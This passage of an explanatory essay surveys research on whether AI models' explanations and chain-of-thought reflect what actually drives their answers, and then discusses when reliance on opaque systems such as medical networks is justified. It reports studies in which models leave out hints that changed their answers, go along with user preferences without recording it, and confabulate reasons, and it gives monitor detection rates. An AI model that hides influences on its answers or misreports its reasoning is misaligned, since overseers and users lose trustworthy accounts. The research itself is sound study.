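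To apply these conditions, the bank would have to change how much the model relies on debts without changing the file, and then see whether the explanation changed. Lowering the debts in the tiler's file isn't enough. The model may then approve the loan and stop mentioning debts, but a model that imitated lenders would do the same.

### Hints that models leave out

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so this reasoning can help to cause the answer, unlike a post hoc explanation. If Claude had written out the carrying first, its answer of 95 might really have come from carrying. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it. They found that answers depended on the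 reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

Even when a model's stated reasoning helps cause its answer, it may leave out other causes. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and, when the model switches to the hinted answer, checking whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, and their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Position similarly influenced the shoppers who chose between identical stockings, and none of them mentioned it either.

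Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint on two models specially trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve models whose weights anyone can download. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and found 10,276 cases in which a written hint had apparently changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, though individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint and on how Young counted, but not much on the model's size.

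| Hint | One model as judge | Keywords, then a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The keyword method counts reasoning as acknowledging the hint if it contains a phrase such as "the professor believes". The single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. If a model notes the professor's opinion and then argues for the same answer on other grounds, its reasoning would pass the keyword test but could fail the judge's. The loan officer could similarly mention the tiler's terrible handwriting and then write at length about her debts.

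Young measured an honesty rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the two judges used different criteria. So it makes little sense to quote a single honesty rate for a model, or to conclude from the higher figure that models have improved.

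The final answer, which is the part people read, may be less informative than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that he told them to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to explain it. Either way, a bank that sent the tiler only the final answer might leave out the most useful information.

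The hints in these tests also point to wrong answers, which may make them easier to notice. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may need to discuss a hint only when it conflicts with the model's own reasoning.

### Influences that arrive by email

A model used in an office is more likely to learn what its user would like to hear, from an email or a file it looks up, than to come across a planted answer key. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied such cues to a user's preference with fifteen downloadable models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked questions with two sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied evidence of which side the user preferred.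 The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. It appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a search the model had apparently run.

They then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to suit the answer to the user. This is stricter than checking whether it mentioned the preference. Someone who monitors the model mainly wants to know how often it goes along with the user and leaves no record of deciding to, which is

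unrecorded share = share of answers that match the preference × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision)

If half of the answers match, and the decision appears in the reasoning for 40% of those, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) match but have reasoning that omits the decision.

All fifteen models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference than when they read a summary. They also recorded it less often when the evidence came from a search than when it came from the user, and the unrecorded share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for searches. Telling the models to credit their sources narrowed this difference for seven of them and widened it for four. Some of the narrowing was not an improvement, because the models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from the user, rather than more often when it came from a search.

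Since each question had only two sides, some answers must have matched the user's preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model took a firm position without any evidence about the user. But a model that picked a side without using the evidence would still match about half the time, and in the experiment between 43% and 58% of answers matched. If models are influenced less by search results than by their users, more of the matches after a search will be coincidences, in which the model made no decision to match the preference and its reasoning has none to record. This could explain part of the difference.

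A monitor might still detect the influence in other ways. Gema and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and score how far each answer had bent towards the user. Its scores would correctly rank an answer that followed the user's preference above one that didn't 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer added at most two percentage points, and made no detectable difference when the evidence came from a search. A weaker monitor benefited slightly more from the reasoning, and it benefited in every condition. Both monitors tended to do worse where the unrecorded share was higher.

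### Models that predict themselves

These tests show what models leave out, but not whether they have privileged access to what they report. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested for such access in *Looking Inward* (2024) by adapting the comparison between people and outside observers. They trained a model to predict a property of its answer to a question, such as the second character, without giving the answer. They trained other models, as the observers, on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other models did.

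Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a model could predict the second character of its answer by silently working out the answer and then reading off that character. The loan officer could likewise predict his own decision by deciding the case in his head, but he would learn nothing about his reasons by doing so.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise a different objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. One model may predict another badly because their different training leads them to respond differently to all sorts of questions. A fair comparison should therefore use an observer as similar as possible to the model being predicted. If an identical twin predicts her own choices better than a stranger does, she may be relying on tastes that her sister shares, and her sister might predict those choices equally well.

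Song and colleagues ran this stricter test on 21 downloadable models, using pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, and researchers can read these probabilities directly from the network. The difference between the two sentences' probabilities measures how strongly the model favors one over the other. The researchers also asked each model in words which sentence was better. They then correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers from which their training had started.

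The models answered well, but a model's answers correlated no more strongly with its own probabilities than with those of a very similar model. None of the correlations exceeded 0.25. Song and colleagues repeated the test by asking which of two words should come next. They included nonsense and random sequences of words so that models couldn't agree simply because they both knew the right answer. Again, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models.

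This is good evidence that answering questions about language and producing language draw on partly different knowledge, but weaker evidence about self-knowledge in general. The researchers asked which sentence was better English, not which one the model was more likely to produce, so a model that answered correctly hadn't misreported anything. The larger models were more accurate when they answered in words than when the researchers judged them by the probabilities they assigned. Song and colleagues also accept that other models or settings might give a positive result. Their models, unlike those of Binder and colleagues, had no training in predicting their own behavior.

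Training may determine whether a model can explain its own decisions accurately. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes models trained to explain their own behaviour. Such a model explained itself more accurately than a second model trained to explain it. The second model's explanations also fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted the first model's. If the second model had only memorised the explanations in its training, they should have fitted the first model's behaviour better.

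### Preferences that researchers put there

Goldberg and later psychologists had to estimate the weights that people give to different factors, but Plunkett and colleagues could choose the weights and train them into a model. They invented a hundred characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the options, such as a condo's ceiling height. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never stated the weights.

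The models learned the preferences well. The weights that best explained their new choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had drawn. The researchers then asked each model how heavily it was weighing each feature. They asked in a fresh conversation, so the model couldn't look back at its earlier choices.

| Correlation of reported weights with those the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
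|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row stands in for an outside observer with ordinary common sense. The weights were random, so Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one, and common sense was almost useless. The models' reports therefore can't have come from common beliefs about what people want. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The same kind of training also helped the models report preferences that nobody had trained into them. For a hundred new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model.

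The best comparable figure that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80, from the study of choices between homes. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the study of homes averaged each person's correlation, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled five features for each of a hundred characters. Their weights also ran from strong dislike to strong liking, so rather crude knowledge can produce a fairly high correlation. If weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, someone who knew only whether each feature counted for or against an option, not how much, would reach 0.87. Getting the direction right 81% of the time would be enough for 0.54.

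Plunkett and colleagues also point out that the models may not have introspected. Training a model to choose high ceilings might separately train it to describe itself as wanting high ceilings. The reports would then be accurate, but they wouldn't depend on the process that makes the choices. If later training changed only the choices, the reports would become false without warning.

### Putting a thought into a network

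Researchers can test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing that state directly. Lindsey did this with a method he calls concept injection. He recorded a model's internal activity when it was asked to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words. This left a pattern that roughly stood for bread. Then he told the model that he might inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

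At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported noticing an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to notice one. It also reported the thought before writing the word for it, so it can't have inferred the answer from its own text.

Lindsey tested some less interesting explanations. One was that injecting a pattern makes a model more likely to say yes to anything, but it had no such effect on unrelated questions whose answer was no. Another was that the pattern makes the model more likely to talk about bread, and that the model claims to notice an injected thought as a way to bring it up. To test this, he told the model that if it noticed nothing, it could talk about any concept. It could then have mentioned bread without claiming to notice anything, but the success rate was still 18%.

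The ability is still narrow. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the pattern. Random patterns, if strong enough, also led it to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named seemed arbitrary. So the model may sometimes be reacting to any disturbance rather than to a particular concept. Lindsey also warns that it may invent other details of the experience, such as a thought seeming "overly intense". His experiments don't directly show that the model registers its state before describing it, which was the last of his conditions.

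Another of his experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. He inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said that it was an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity before the reply, the model more often said it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason for having thought of it. This suggests that the model was checking the word against some trace of what it had been about to say. It also shows that a model can consult a real internal state and still give a false account of where that state came from.

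A model that always detected thoughts injected into it might still be unable to explain a loan decision. The applicant wants to know what caused the refusal, and the model could correctly report that it had considered debt without being able to tell whether debt was the cause.

### How much an explanation helps a reader

All these tests ask whether a report is true of the model. It is also possible to measure how useful the report is to someone who wants to predict the model. A reader sees one of its decisions and guesses what it will decide in a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. If A₀ is the share of correct guesses without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, the gain in predictability is

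(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The gain is the share of the reader's errors that the explanation removes. If correct guesses rise from 70% to 82%, the explanation has removed 12 of the original 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 40%. An explanation that raises them from 94% to 97% adds only three points, but it removes half of the errors. A negative gain means the explanation made the reader's guesses worse.

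Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, introduced this measure and applied it to 18 models. They took 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them differing in one or two features, from real data about heart disease, incomes, bank customers and other subjects. The readers were five other language models. Every model's explanations removed some of the readers' errors, between 11% and 36.5%. The explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, and most with predicting diabetes, where it was 42.8%.

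Part of the remaining error arises because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so even a reader who knew a model's most likely answer to every question would sometimes guess wrong. For Qwen3-32B, such a reader would have had a gain of 77.8%, while the model's explanations gave a gain of 35.6%, less than half of what was possible.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five families. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, whose own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors, compared with 31.7% for the replacements. It was smallest for the Gemma 3 models, at 35.0% and 33.2%. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as privileged access, and it is some evidence for that. But in every family, the replacements removed at least 88% as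 many errors as the model's own explanations, though they came from models with access only to the question and the answer. The objection by Song and colleagues applies here too, since the replacements all came from other families and a closely related model's explanations might have done just as well.

Despite the average gain, some explanations misled readers. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five readers guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men, although its explanation implied that it would again not swerve.

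The measure can give a perfect score to a false account of how a system decides. If the officer who checks income first claimed to add points, the tiler could use his explanation to predict all his decisions, even though he never adds anything. That would be enough if she only wanted to know what to change before applying again. But it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether he had looked at her debts.

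The choice of reader also matters. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models are unusual readers because they tend to solve the task themselves. The researchers had models predict the output of a program that classified short texts, and chose test cases so that the program was wrong in half of them. A model that always gave the correct classification would therefore have predicted the program's output 50% of the time. On several sets of texts, models that knew only the task and the category names scored above 70%, so they must have shared many of the program's mistakes. Explanations then changed their predictions very little. When the researchers hid the category names, the most successful explanations were ones that revealed them.

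Mayne and colleagues subtract what the reader could guess without the explanation, so this habit doesn't inflate their figures. But because of it, a small gain may be due to an inattentive reader as much as to a poor explanation. Human readers would be a useful check, and Hong and Roth (2026) tested people alongside models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Mayne and colleagues describe their results as positive too.

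The score could also mislead developers who want to raise it. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a model to behave as its explanations say it will. This made the model easier to predict in general, and readers who hadn't seen the explanation predicted it correctly 78.5% of the time, up from 73%. Suppose that readers who had seen the explanation were right 85% of the time both before and after the training. The gain, which is the share of errors the explanation removes, would fall from 44% to 30%, even though readers with the explanation predicted the model as well as before.

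### People and models on similar tests

The table compares these results with those for people. The figures in a row come from different tasks, so small differences between them mean nothing. Most of the people gave their accounts after deciding, while the models in the first row wrote theirs before answering. Companies have since replaced many of these models with newer ones, which may do better or worse. The last row has no human figure because nobody has been able to inject a precise thought into a person's brain and ask about it.

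| Test | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning a hint that led to the answer | Maier's cords: fewer than a third | Chen and colleagues: 25% and 39%. Young: 40% to 90%, depending on the model |
| Correlation of reported weights with fitted ones | Morris and colleagues: 0.80 and 0.86 for homes, 0.57 for films | Plunkett and colleagues: 0.54 and 0.50, or 0.74 and 0.75 after training |
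| Own account compared with an outsider's | Morris and colleagues: 0.80 against 0.63 for homes, 0.57 against 0.32 for films | Mayne and colleagues: 30–36% of a reader's errors removed, against 28–33%. Song and colleagues: no advantage for knowledge of language |
| Rejecting a choice that the experimenter made for them | Johansson and colleagues: 13% at once, about 26% including later suspicions | Lindsey: usually, but less often if he injected the idea first |
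| Noticing and naming an injected thought | No comparable test | Lindsey: about 20% at best, with no false alarms in 100 trials |

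## When it is justified to rely on an opaque system

A doctor gives a network a patient's chest scan, and it outputs "pneumonia". She can't follow the computation, and the available explanations of it are partial at best. But she may not need an explanation, because her question is whether the patient has pneumonia. People believe what they see and remember without knowing how sight and memory work, and hardly anyone thinks all of these beliefs are unjustified.

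### Two views of justified belief

Alvin Goldman proposed reliabilism in 1979. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to get things right, so one success isn't enough. Durán and Formanek borrow Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a bad machine makes a good cup only by luck.

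The rival view is that a belief is justified only if the believer could find grounds for it by reflecting. A process that works well doesn't help justify her belief if she has no reason to think that it works. Durán describes a version of this view for algorithms, which he contrasts with his own. In that version, a person is justified in believing an output only if someone has shown her how the algorithm arrived at it and she has reason to think that it really worked that way. The doctor would then need a transparent network, or at least a faithful explanation of an opaque one.

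### The chicken sexer, Norman and Truetemp

Hatcheries employ people to sort day-old chicks by sex. In the philosophers' story, an expert sorts them almost perfectly without knowing how. She may even think she sees a difference when in fact she smells it. Most people would say she is justified in believing that a chick is male, which seems to favour reliabilism. Real chick sexers can say more than the story suggests. The psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar reported in 1987 that brief instruction about the shape of one small structure raised beginners' scores on a set of photographs from about 60% to 84%, close to experts' scores on the same photographs.

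Two other stories favour the access view. Laurence BonJour's Norman (1980) is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence that such a power exists or that he has it. He comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thinks this belief is irrational, since from Norman's own point of view it is no better than a hunch. Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp (1990) has a tiny device in his head, implanted without his knowledge, that measures the temperature and causes him to believe the correct figure. He has never checked these beliefs against a thermometer, and Lehrer denies that he knows what the temperature is.

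Goldman, a reliabilist, argued that Norman should have noticed that he had no signs of any such power, and that this undermines his belief even though a reliable process produced it. Others distrust the stories. In an experiment published in 2008, Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg found that people's verdicts on Truetemp depended on which other story they had just read.

But the sexer differs from the other two in a way that doesn't depend on fine intuitions. The chicks grow up, so she and her employer find out how often she was right. Suppose Norman kept a notebook of his hunches, compared them with the next day's newspaper, and found that the first two hundred were all correct. He still wouldn't know how he does it, but it would no longer be irrational for him to believe the next one. He had lacked evidence that his power works, and he could get that evidence without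 learning anything about its mechanism.

### The network's grounds and the doctor's

The network's grounds for "pneumonia" are whatever it responded to in the scan, perhaps a shadow low in the left lung. The doctor's grounds are the output and her evidence that such outputs are usually right. She can have good grounds of her own while knowing nothing about the network's. The two views of justification then agree about her, and they disagree only when the evidence and the facts come apart:

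| The network | The doctor's evidence | Reliabilism | Access view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | A sound study of its accuracy | Justified | Justified |
| Reliable | None, like Norman | Justified, unless something undermines the belief | Not justified |
| Unreliable | A forged study that she has no reason to doubt | Not justified | Justified |
| Unreliable | None | Not justified | Not justified |

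The doctor cannot tell the first row from the third without more evidence. So in practice, she should find out how reliable the network is on either view. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* makes this a duty of anyone who uses such a system, since errors can have serious moral and legal consequences. Only a demanding form of the access view, like the one Durán describes, also requires her to see how the network reached its answer.

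### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek developed computational reliabilism for simulations, and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied it to medicine. Their example is an imaginary system, "dose-AI", that calculates doses of chemotherapy. The argument runs as follows:

1. The doctor's belief that the dose is right results from dose-AI.
2. Dose-AI is reliable, meaning that most of its results are trustworthy.
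3. A belief that results from a reliable process is justified.
4. So the doctor's belief that the dose is right is justified.

None of the premises is about the steps of the computation, so she doesn't have to check those steps. The third premise is reliabilism itself. The second is a claim about one system that needs supporting evidence.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of such evidence. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations or carries out the intended model, while validation compares its results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives when researchers build the model differently, because a result that appears in only one version may come from a quirk of that version. The third is the record of methods that have worked or failed before. The fourth is expert judgment,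 which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek also depart in one respect from Goldman, who holds that a person can be justified without being able to show that her process is reliable. They don't require a researcher to justify every step of the computation, but if she claims that a test has shown a simulation to be reliable, she must give reasons for trusting the test. If a simulation needs random numbers and the program that supplies them is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however good the rest of the simulation is. Each check may therefore need a further check, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends. Their view is thus closer to the access view than its name suggests, since somebody must have access to evidence of reliability, though not to the steps of the computation.

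Durán and Jongsma think that explanation methods can't replace this evidence. If a second program explains what the first one does, a doctor needs some reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This concern is fair, since the saliency maps hardly changed when researchers randomised the network. But explanations can still be useful, because researchers can test them too. Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They write that computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but also that it is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

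### Lithium and aspirin

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. They have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since the middle of the twentieth century, and researchers still aren't sure why it works. Aspirin relieved pain for some seventy years before anyone discovered how. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors who accept such treatments have no good reason to reject an accurate network on the grounds that nobody can explain it. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this a consistency argument because it applies the same evidential standards to networks that medicine applies to its other tools.

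Plausible explanations have also done harm in medicine. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from coming back. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. If doctors had given more weight to results than to the theory, many women would have had smaller operations.

Chan (2023) rejects the lithium argument in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*. The comparison does have limits. Trials of lithium measure what happens to patients when doctors prescribe it, whereas studies of a network's accuracy usually measure how often its outputs match known diagnoses, not whether patients do better when doctors use it. So the precedent supports relying on networks whose effects on patients have been tested in trials, and many have not been tested this way. A doctor who prescribes lithium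 can also usually explain why the patient needs it, namely that he has bipolar disorder, but if a network made the diagnosis, she can't explain the diagnosis itself.

Another worry is that the doctor rarely tests anything herself and depends on people who did. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that scientists can depend on colleagues whose work they can't check because they trust them, and that only someone able to take responsibility can be trusted. Scientists can rely on an instrument but can't trust it, and this is acceptable as long as some trustworthy person understands how it works and answers for it. No such person exists for an opaque network, so Koskinen considers the reliance blind.

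Calling reliance on an opaque network "blind" seems too strong if a competent team has tested it. The team doesn't understand the network, but it understands the test and can take responsibility for having run it honestly. Much the same was true of aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. However, the team can vouch only for cases like the ones it tested, and problems often arise when the network is used on other cases.

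### When the record doesn't cover the patient

Suppose that the pneumonia network is 99% accurate on common cases, which make up 90% of patients, and 59% accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.891 + 0.059 = 0.95

A brochure could truthfully advertise 95%. For a patient with an unusual chest, though, the network is not much better than a coin.

This is an instance of the generality problem. The process behind the doctor's belief can be described as "using this network", which is 95% reliable, or as "using this network on an unusual chest", which is 59% reliable. Reliabilists need a rule for which description counts, and they haven't agreed on one. Computational reliabilism has the same problem. Buijsman and Durán (2024) acknowledge in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that it doesn't settle which range of cases a model is reliable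 for, and that people have to work this out for each application.

One network learned to imitate part of a climate model. It was very accurate on its test set, but it broke down once the sea surface warmed by more than 4 degrees beyond what it had seen in training. People use climate models to study a warmer world, so its test results were the weakest guide in the cases that mattered. AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, has had less of this trouble. One explanation is that scientists already had examples of nearly all the shapes that single sections of protein take, so few new proteins differ much from known ones.

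Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of patient helps if researchers know which kinds matter and have tested enough of each. But if the study included only ten patients with chests like the current patient's, and the network was right about six, its true accuracy for them could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Narrower groups resemble the patient more closely, but they contain fewer people, so the doctor gets a less precise estimate of accuracy.

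If she can't tell common cases from unusual ones, she can reasonably be 95% confident. But if she sees that the patient has had part of a lung removed, and the study included hardly anyone like him, she has a reason to stop relying on the overall figure. So she needs to know something about the limits of the network's record. Knowing how the network works inside may help her guess at those limits, as it could have with the steering network and the bridge.

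### The asthma patients

A network can be accurate for a reason that makes it dangerous to use. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that patients at low risk could recover at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model that learned readable rules from the same data included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule fitted the records because hospitals put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, which saved many of them.

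In the case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, the rule came from the readable model, as Sullivan (2022) points out in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*. People often retell the case as a discovery about the neural network, but as far as Sullivan knows, nobody applied an explanation method to the network. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned something similar, and they decided not to use the network.

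More testing on hospital records wouldn't have revealed the danger. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A network that puts their risk at 5% would be accurate on the hospital's records, including those it wasn't trained on. But if the hospital sends these patients home because of that estimate, the estimate becomes wrong, because their risk rises to 20%.

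A reliabilist can reply that the network was reliable about the question it learned to answer, which was who would die under the usual care. The mistake was to use it to predict who would be safe without that care. The researchers had assumed that a patient at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. This reply seems right, and it means that a system can be called reliable only about a particular claim. Transparency is still useful, because the researchers could read the rule and notice their false assumption before anyone died of it. A trial that sent some patients home would also have exposed the assumption, but only after patients had died. The researchers also needed to know how hospitals treat asthma, since someone without that knowledge might have read the rule and believed it.

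### An accurate network that nobody should believe

Durán discusses a 2016 network meant to recognise criminals by their faces. The computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained it on more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. It scored 0.954 on a measure for which guessing gives 0.5, which means that, given a random photograph from each group, it ranks the two correctly about 95% of the time. (Durán takes the figure to mean that it classified about 95% of faces correctly, which isn't quite the same.) When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it hadn't merely memorised the original photographs.

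Durán holds that nobody is justified in believing that a man is a criminal on the basis of a neural network's output, however accurate the network is. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the network does not reflect. He therefore argues that a reliable system should be accurate, fit established scientific knowledge, and survive criticism by the relevant communities.

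The verdict is surely correct, but these extra conditions fit poorly with reliabilism. If a process gave true answers 95% of the time, Goldman's original view would count the resulting beliefs as justified, with or without a scientific theory. It may be simpler to deny that the network was reliable at the task people would want it for, since it may have learned to tell two sources of photographs apart. Even if it hadn't, its measured accuracy would not hold for people on the street.

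Suppose the classifier is right about 95% of people with convictions and 95% of people without, and the police use it in a town of 10,000 where 1% have convictions. It will flag 95 of the 100 people with convictions and 495 of the other 9,900, so about 84% of the people it flags will have no conviction. In the original sample, where about two-fifths of the photographs showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted, about 7% of the flagged faces would have been flagged wrongly. The same arithmetic applies to a rare disease, so the doctor needs to know how often a *positive* result is right among patients like hers.

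### Believing a result and acting on it

Dose-AI might recommend the right dose for 999 patients and a fatal one for the thousandth. Durán reports Humphreys's argument that reliability depends on how serious a system's errors are as well as how rare they are. Alternatively, one could define reliability only by how rare errors are and say that their seriousness affects what the doctor should do. She may be justified in believing that the dose is right but still be reckless if she gives it without checking that it is within a safe range.

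Durán and Jongsma similarly think that a doctor needs a justified belief in a result before acting on it, but that this belief is not enough to justify acting. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the algorithm and want to put safety first.

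The disagreement can be written down. Let p be the probability of infection, h the harm of leaving an infection untreated, and c the harm of giving antibiotics to a baby who doesn't need them. Treating at once does less expected harm than waiting if p × h is greater than (1 − p) × c, which is the same as

p > c / (h + c)

A doctor who thinks that leaving a sick baby untreated is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one should treat any baby whose risk of being sick is above 10%. A doctor who thinks it is three times as bad should wait until the risk is above 25%. If the algorithm puts the risk at 20%, the first doctor should treat the baby and the second should wait, and making the algorithm more reliable won't resolve their disagreement.

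*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* claims that most people already treat machine learning as reliabilists would, trusting whatever works. It argues that when using a model requires moral justification, reliability cannot provide it, and that institutions must put sound human procedures around the outputs as a moral "wrapper". This doesn't refute reliabilism as an account of justified belief, because Goldman's theory was never meant to settle moral questions such as whom a hospital should treat first.

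### Outputs that only suggest something

The doctor can sometimes avoid relying on the network by treating "pneumonia" as a suggestion and ordering a test that settles the matter. The philosopher Eamon Duede has argued that people who worry about opacity in science often overlook this use. He applies an old distinction between discovery, which is how a scientist comes to think of a hypothesis, and justification, which is the evidence that supports it. If a chemist gets an idea from a dream and an experiment confirms it, the experiment justifies the idea, and she doesn't need to explain how the dream produced it.

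One of his examples comes from mathematics. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict one property of knots from a list of others, then identified the three that most affected its predictions. Mathematicians used these to form a conjecture, found that it was false, and proved a corrected version. The proof justifies the theorem, so a reader can accept it without any opinion of the network. Durán mentions a case from medicine, in which researchers used BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The evidence that the drug helps comes from later clinical trials.

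Duede's argument is convincing where an independent check exists and people carry it out. In a hospital, they may check only some outputs. If the network outputs "pneumonia", the doctor orders the test, but if it outputs "healthy", she may send the patient home. The output then determines which hypotheses go unchecked, and she relies entirely on the network for the patients it misses. A prediction that someone will die within a year is an even harder case, because by the time anyone can check it, it is too late to use.

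### From the model to the world

Scientists often want to learn from a network as well as use its outputs, for example to find out what causes an illness it can predict. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle is weak evidence that the features a model relies on matter in the world outside the model, which she calls *link uncertainty*. She considers opacity a smaller obstacle because explanation methods can usually show, at a high level, which features the model relies on. Even with the readable pneumonia model, anyone who took its rule about asthma as a fact about the disease would have misunderstood the disease. Sullivan adds that how much evidence is enough depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do, so the question isn't purely scientific.

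A stronger claim appears in Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They consider a chain of approximations:

f ← h ← g

Here f is the phenomenon, h is the network that predicts it, and g is an explanation of the network. Researchers establish that h is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens, and that g is faithful by comparing it with h. Neither comparison involves how the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Oh and Jin conclude that even a perfectly reliable network and a perfectly faithful explanation don't together show how the world works.

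Even a network that predicts an outcome perfectly may not show what causes it. Suppose a poison always causes both a fever and a rash, and nothing else causes the rash. A network that looks only at the rash will predict the fever without error, and a faithful explanation of its predictions will name the rash. A doctor who concludes that the rash causes the fever will prescribe a skin cream, which won't treat the fever.

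Someone might object that the network wasn't perfectly reliable, since it would fail as soon as people started using the cream. If a network also correctly predicted what happens when people treat the rash or block the poison, a faithful explanation of it would reveal a good deal about causes. This doesn't refute Oh and Jin, because they count experiments on the phenomenon among the outside evidence a scientist must add, but it shows how much their conclusion depends on what "reliable" covers. When a model has been tested only on records, there is a wide gap between explaining the model and explaining the phenomenon, and experiments can narrow it.

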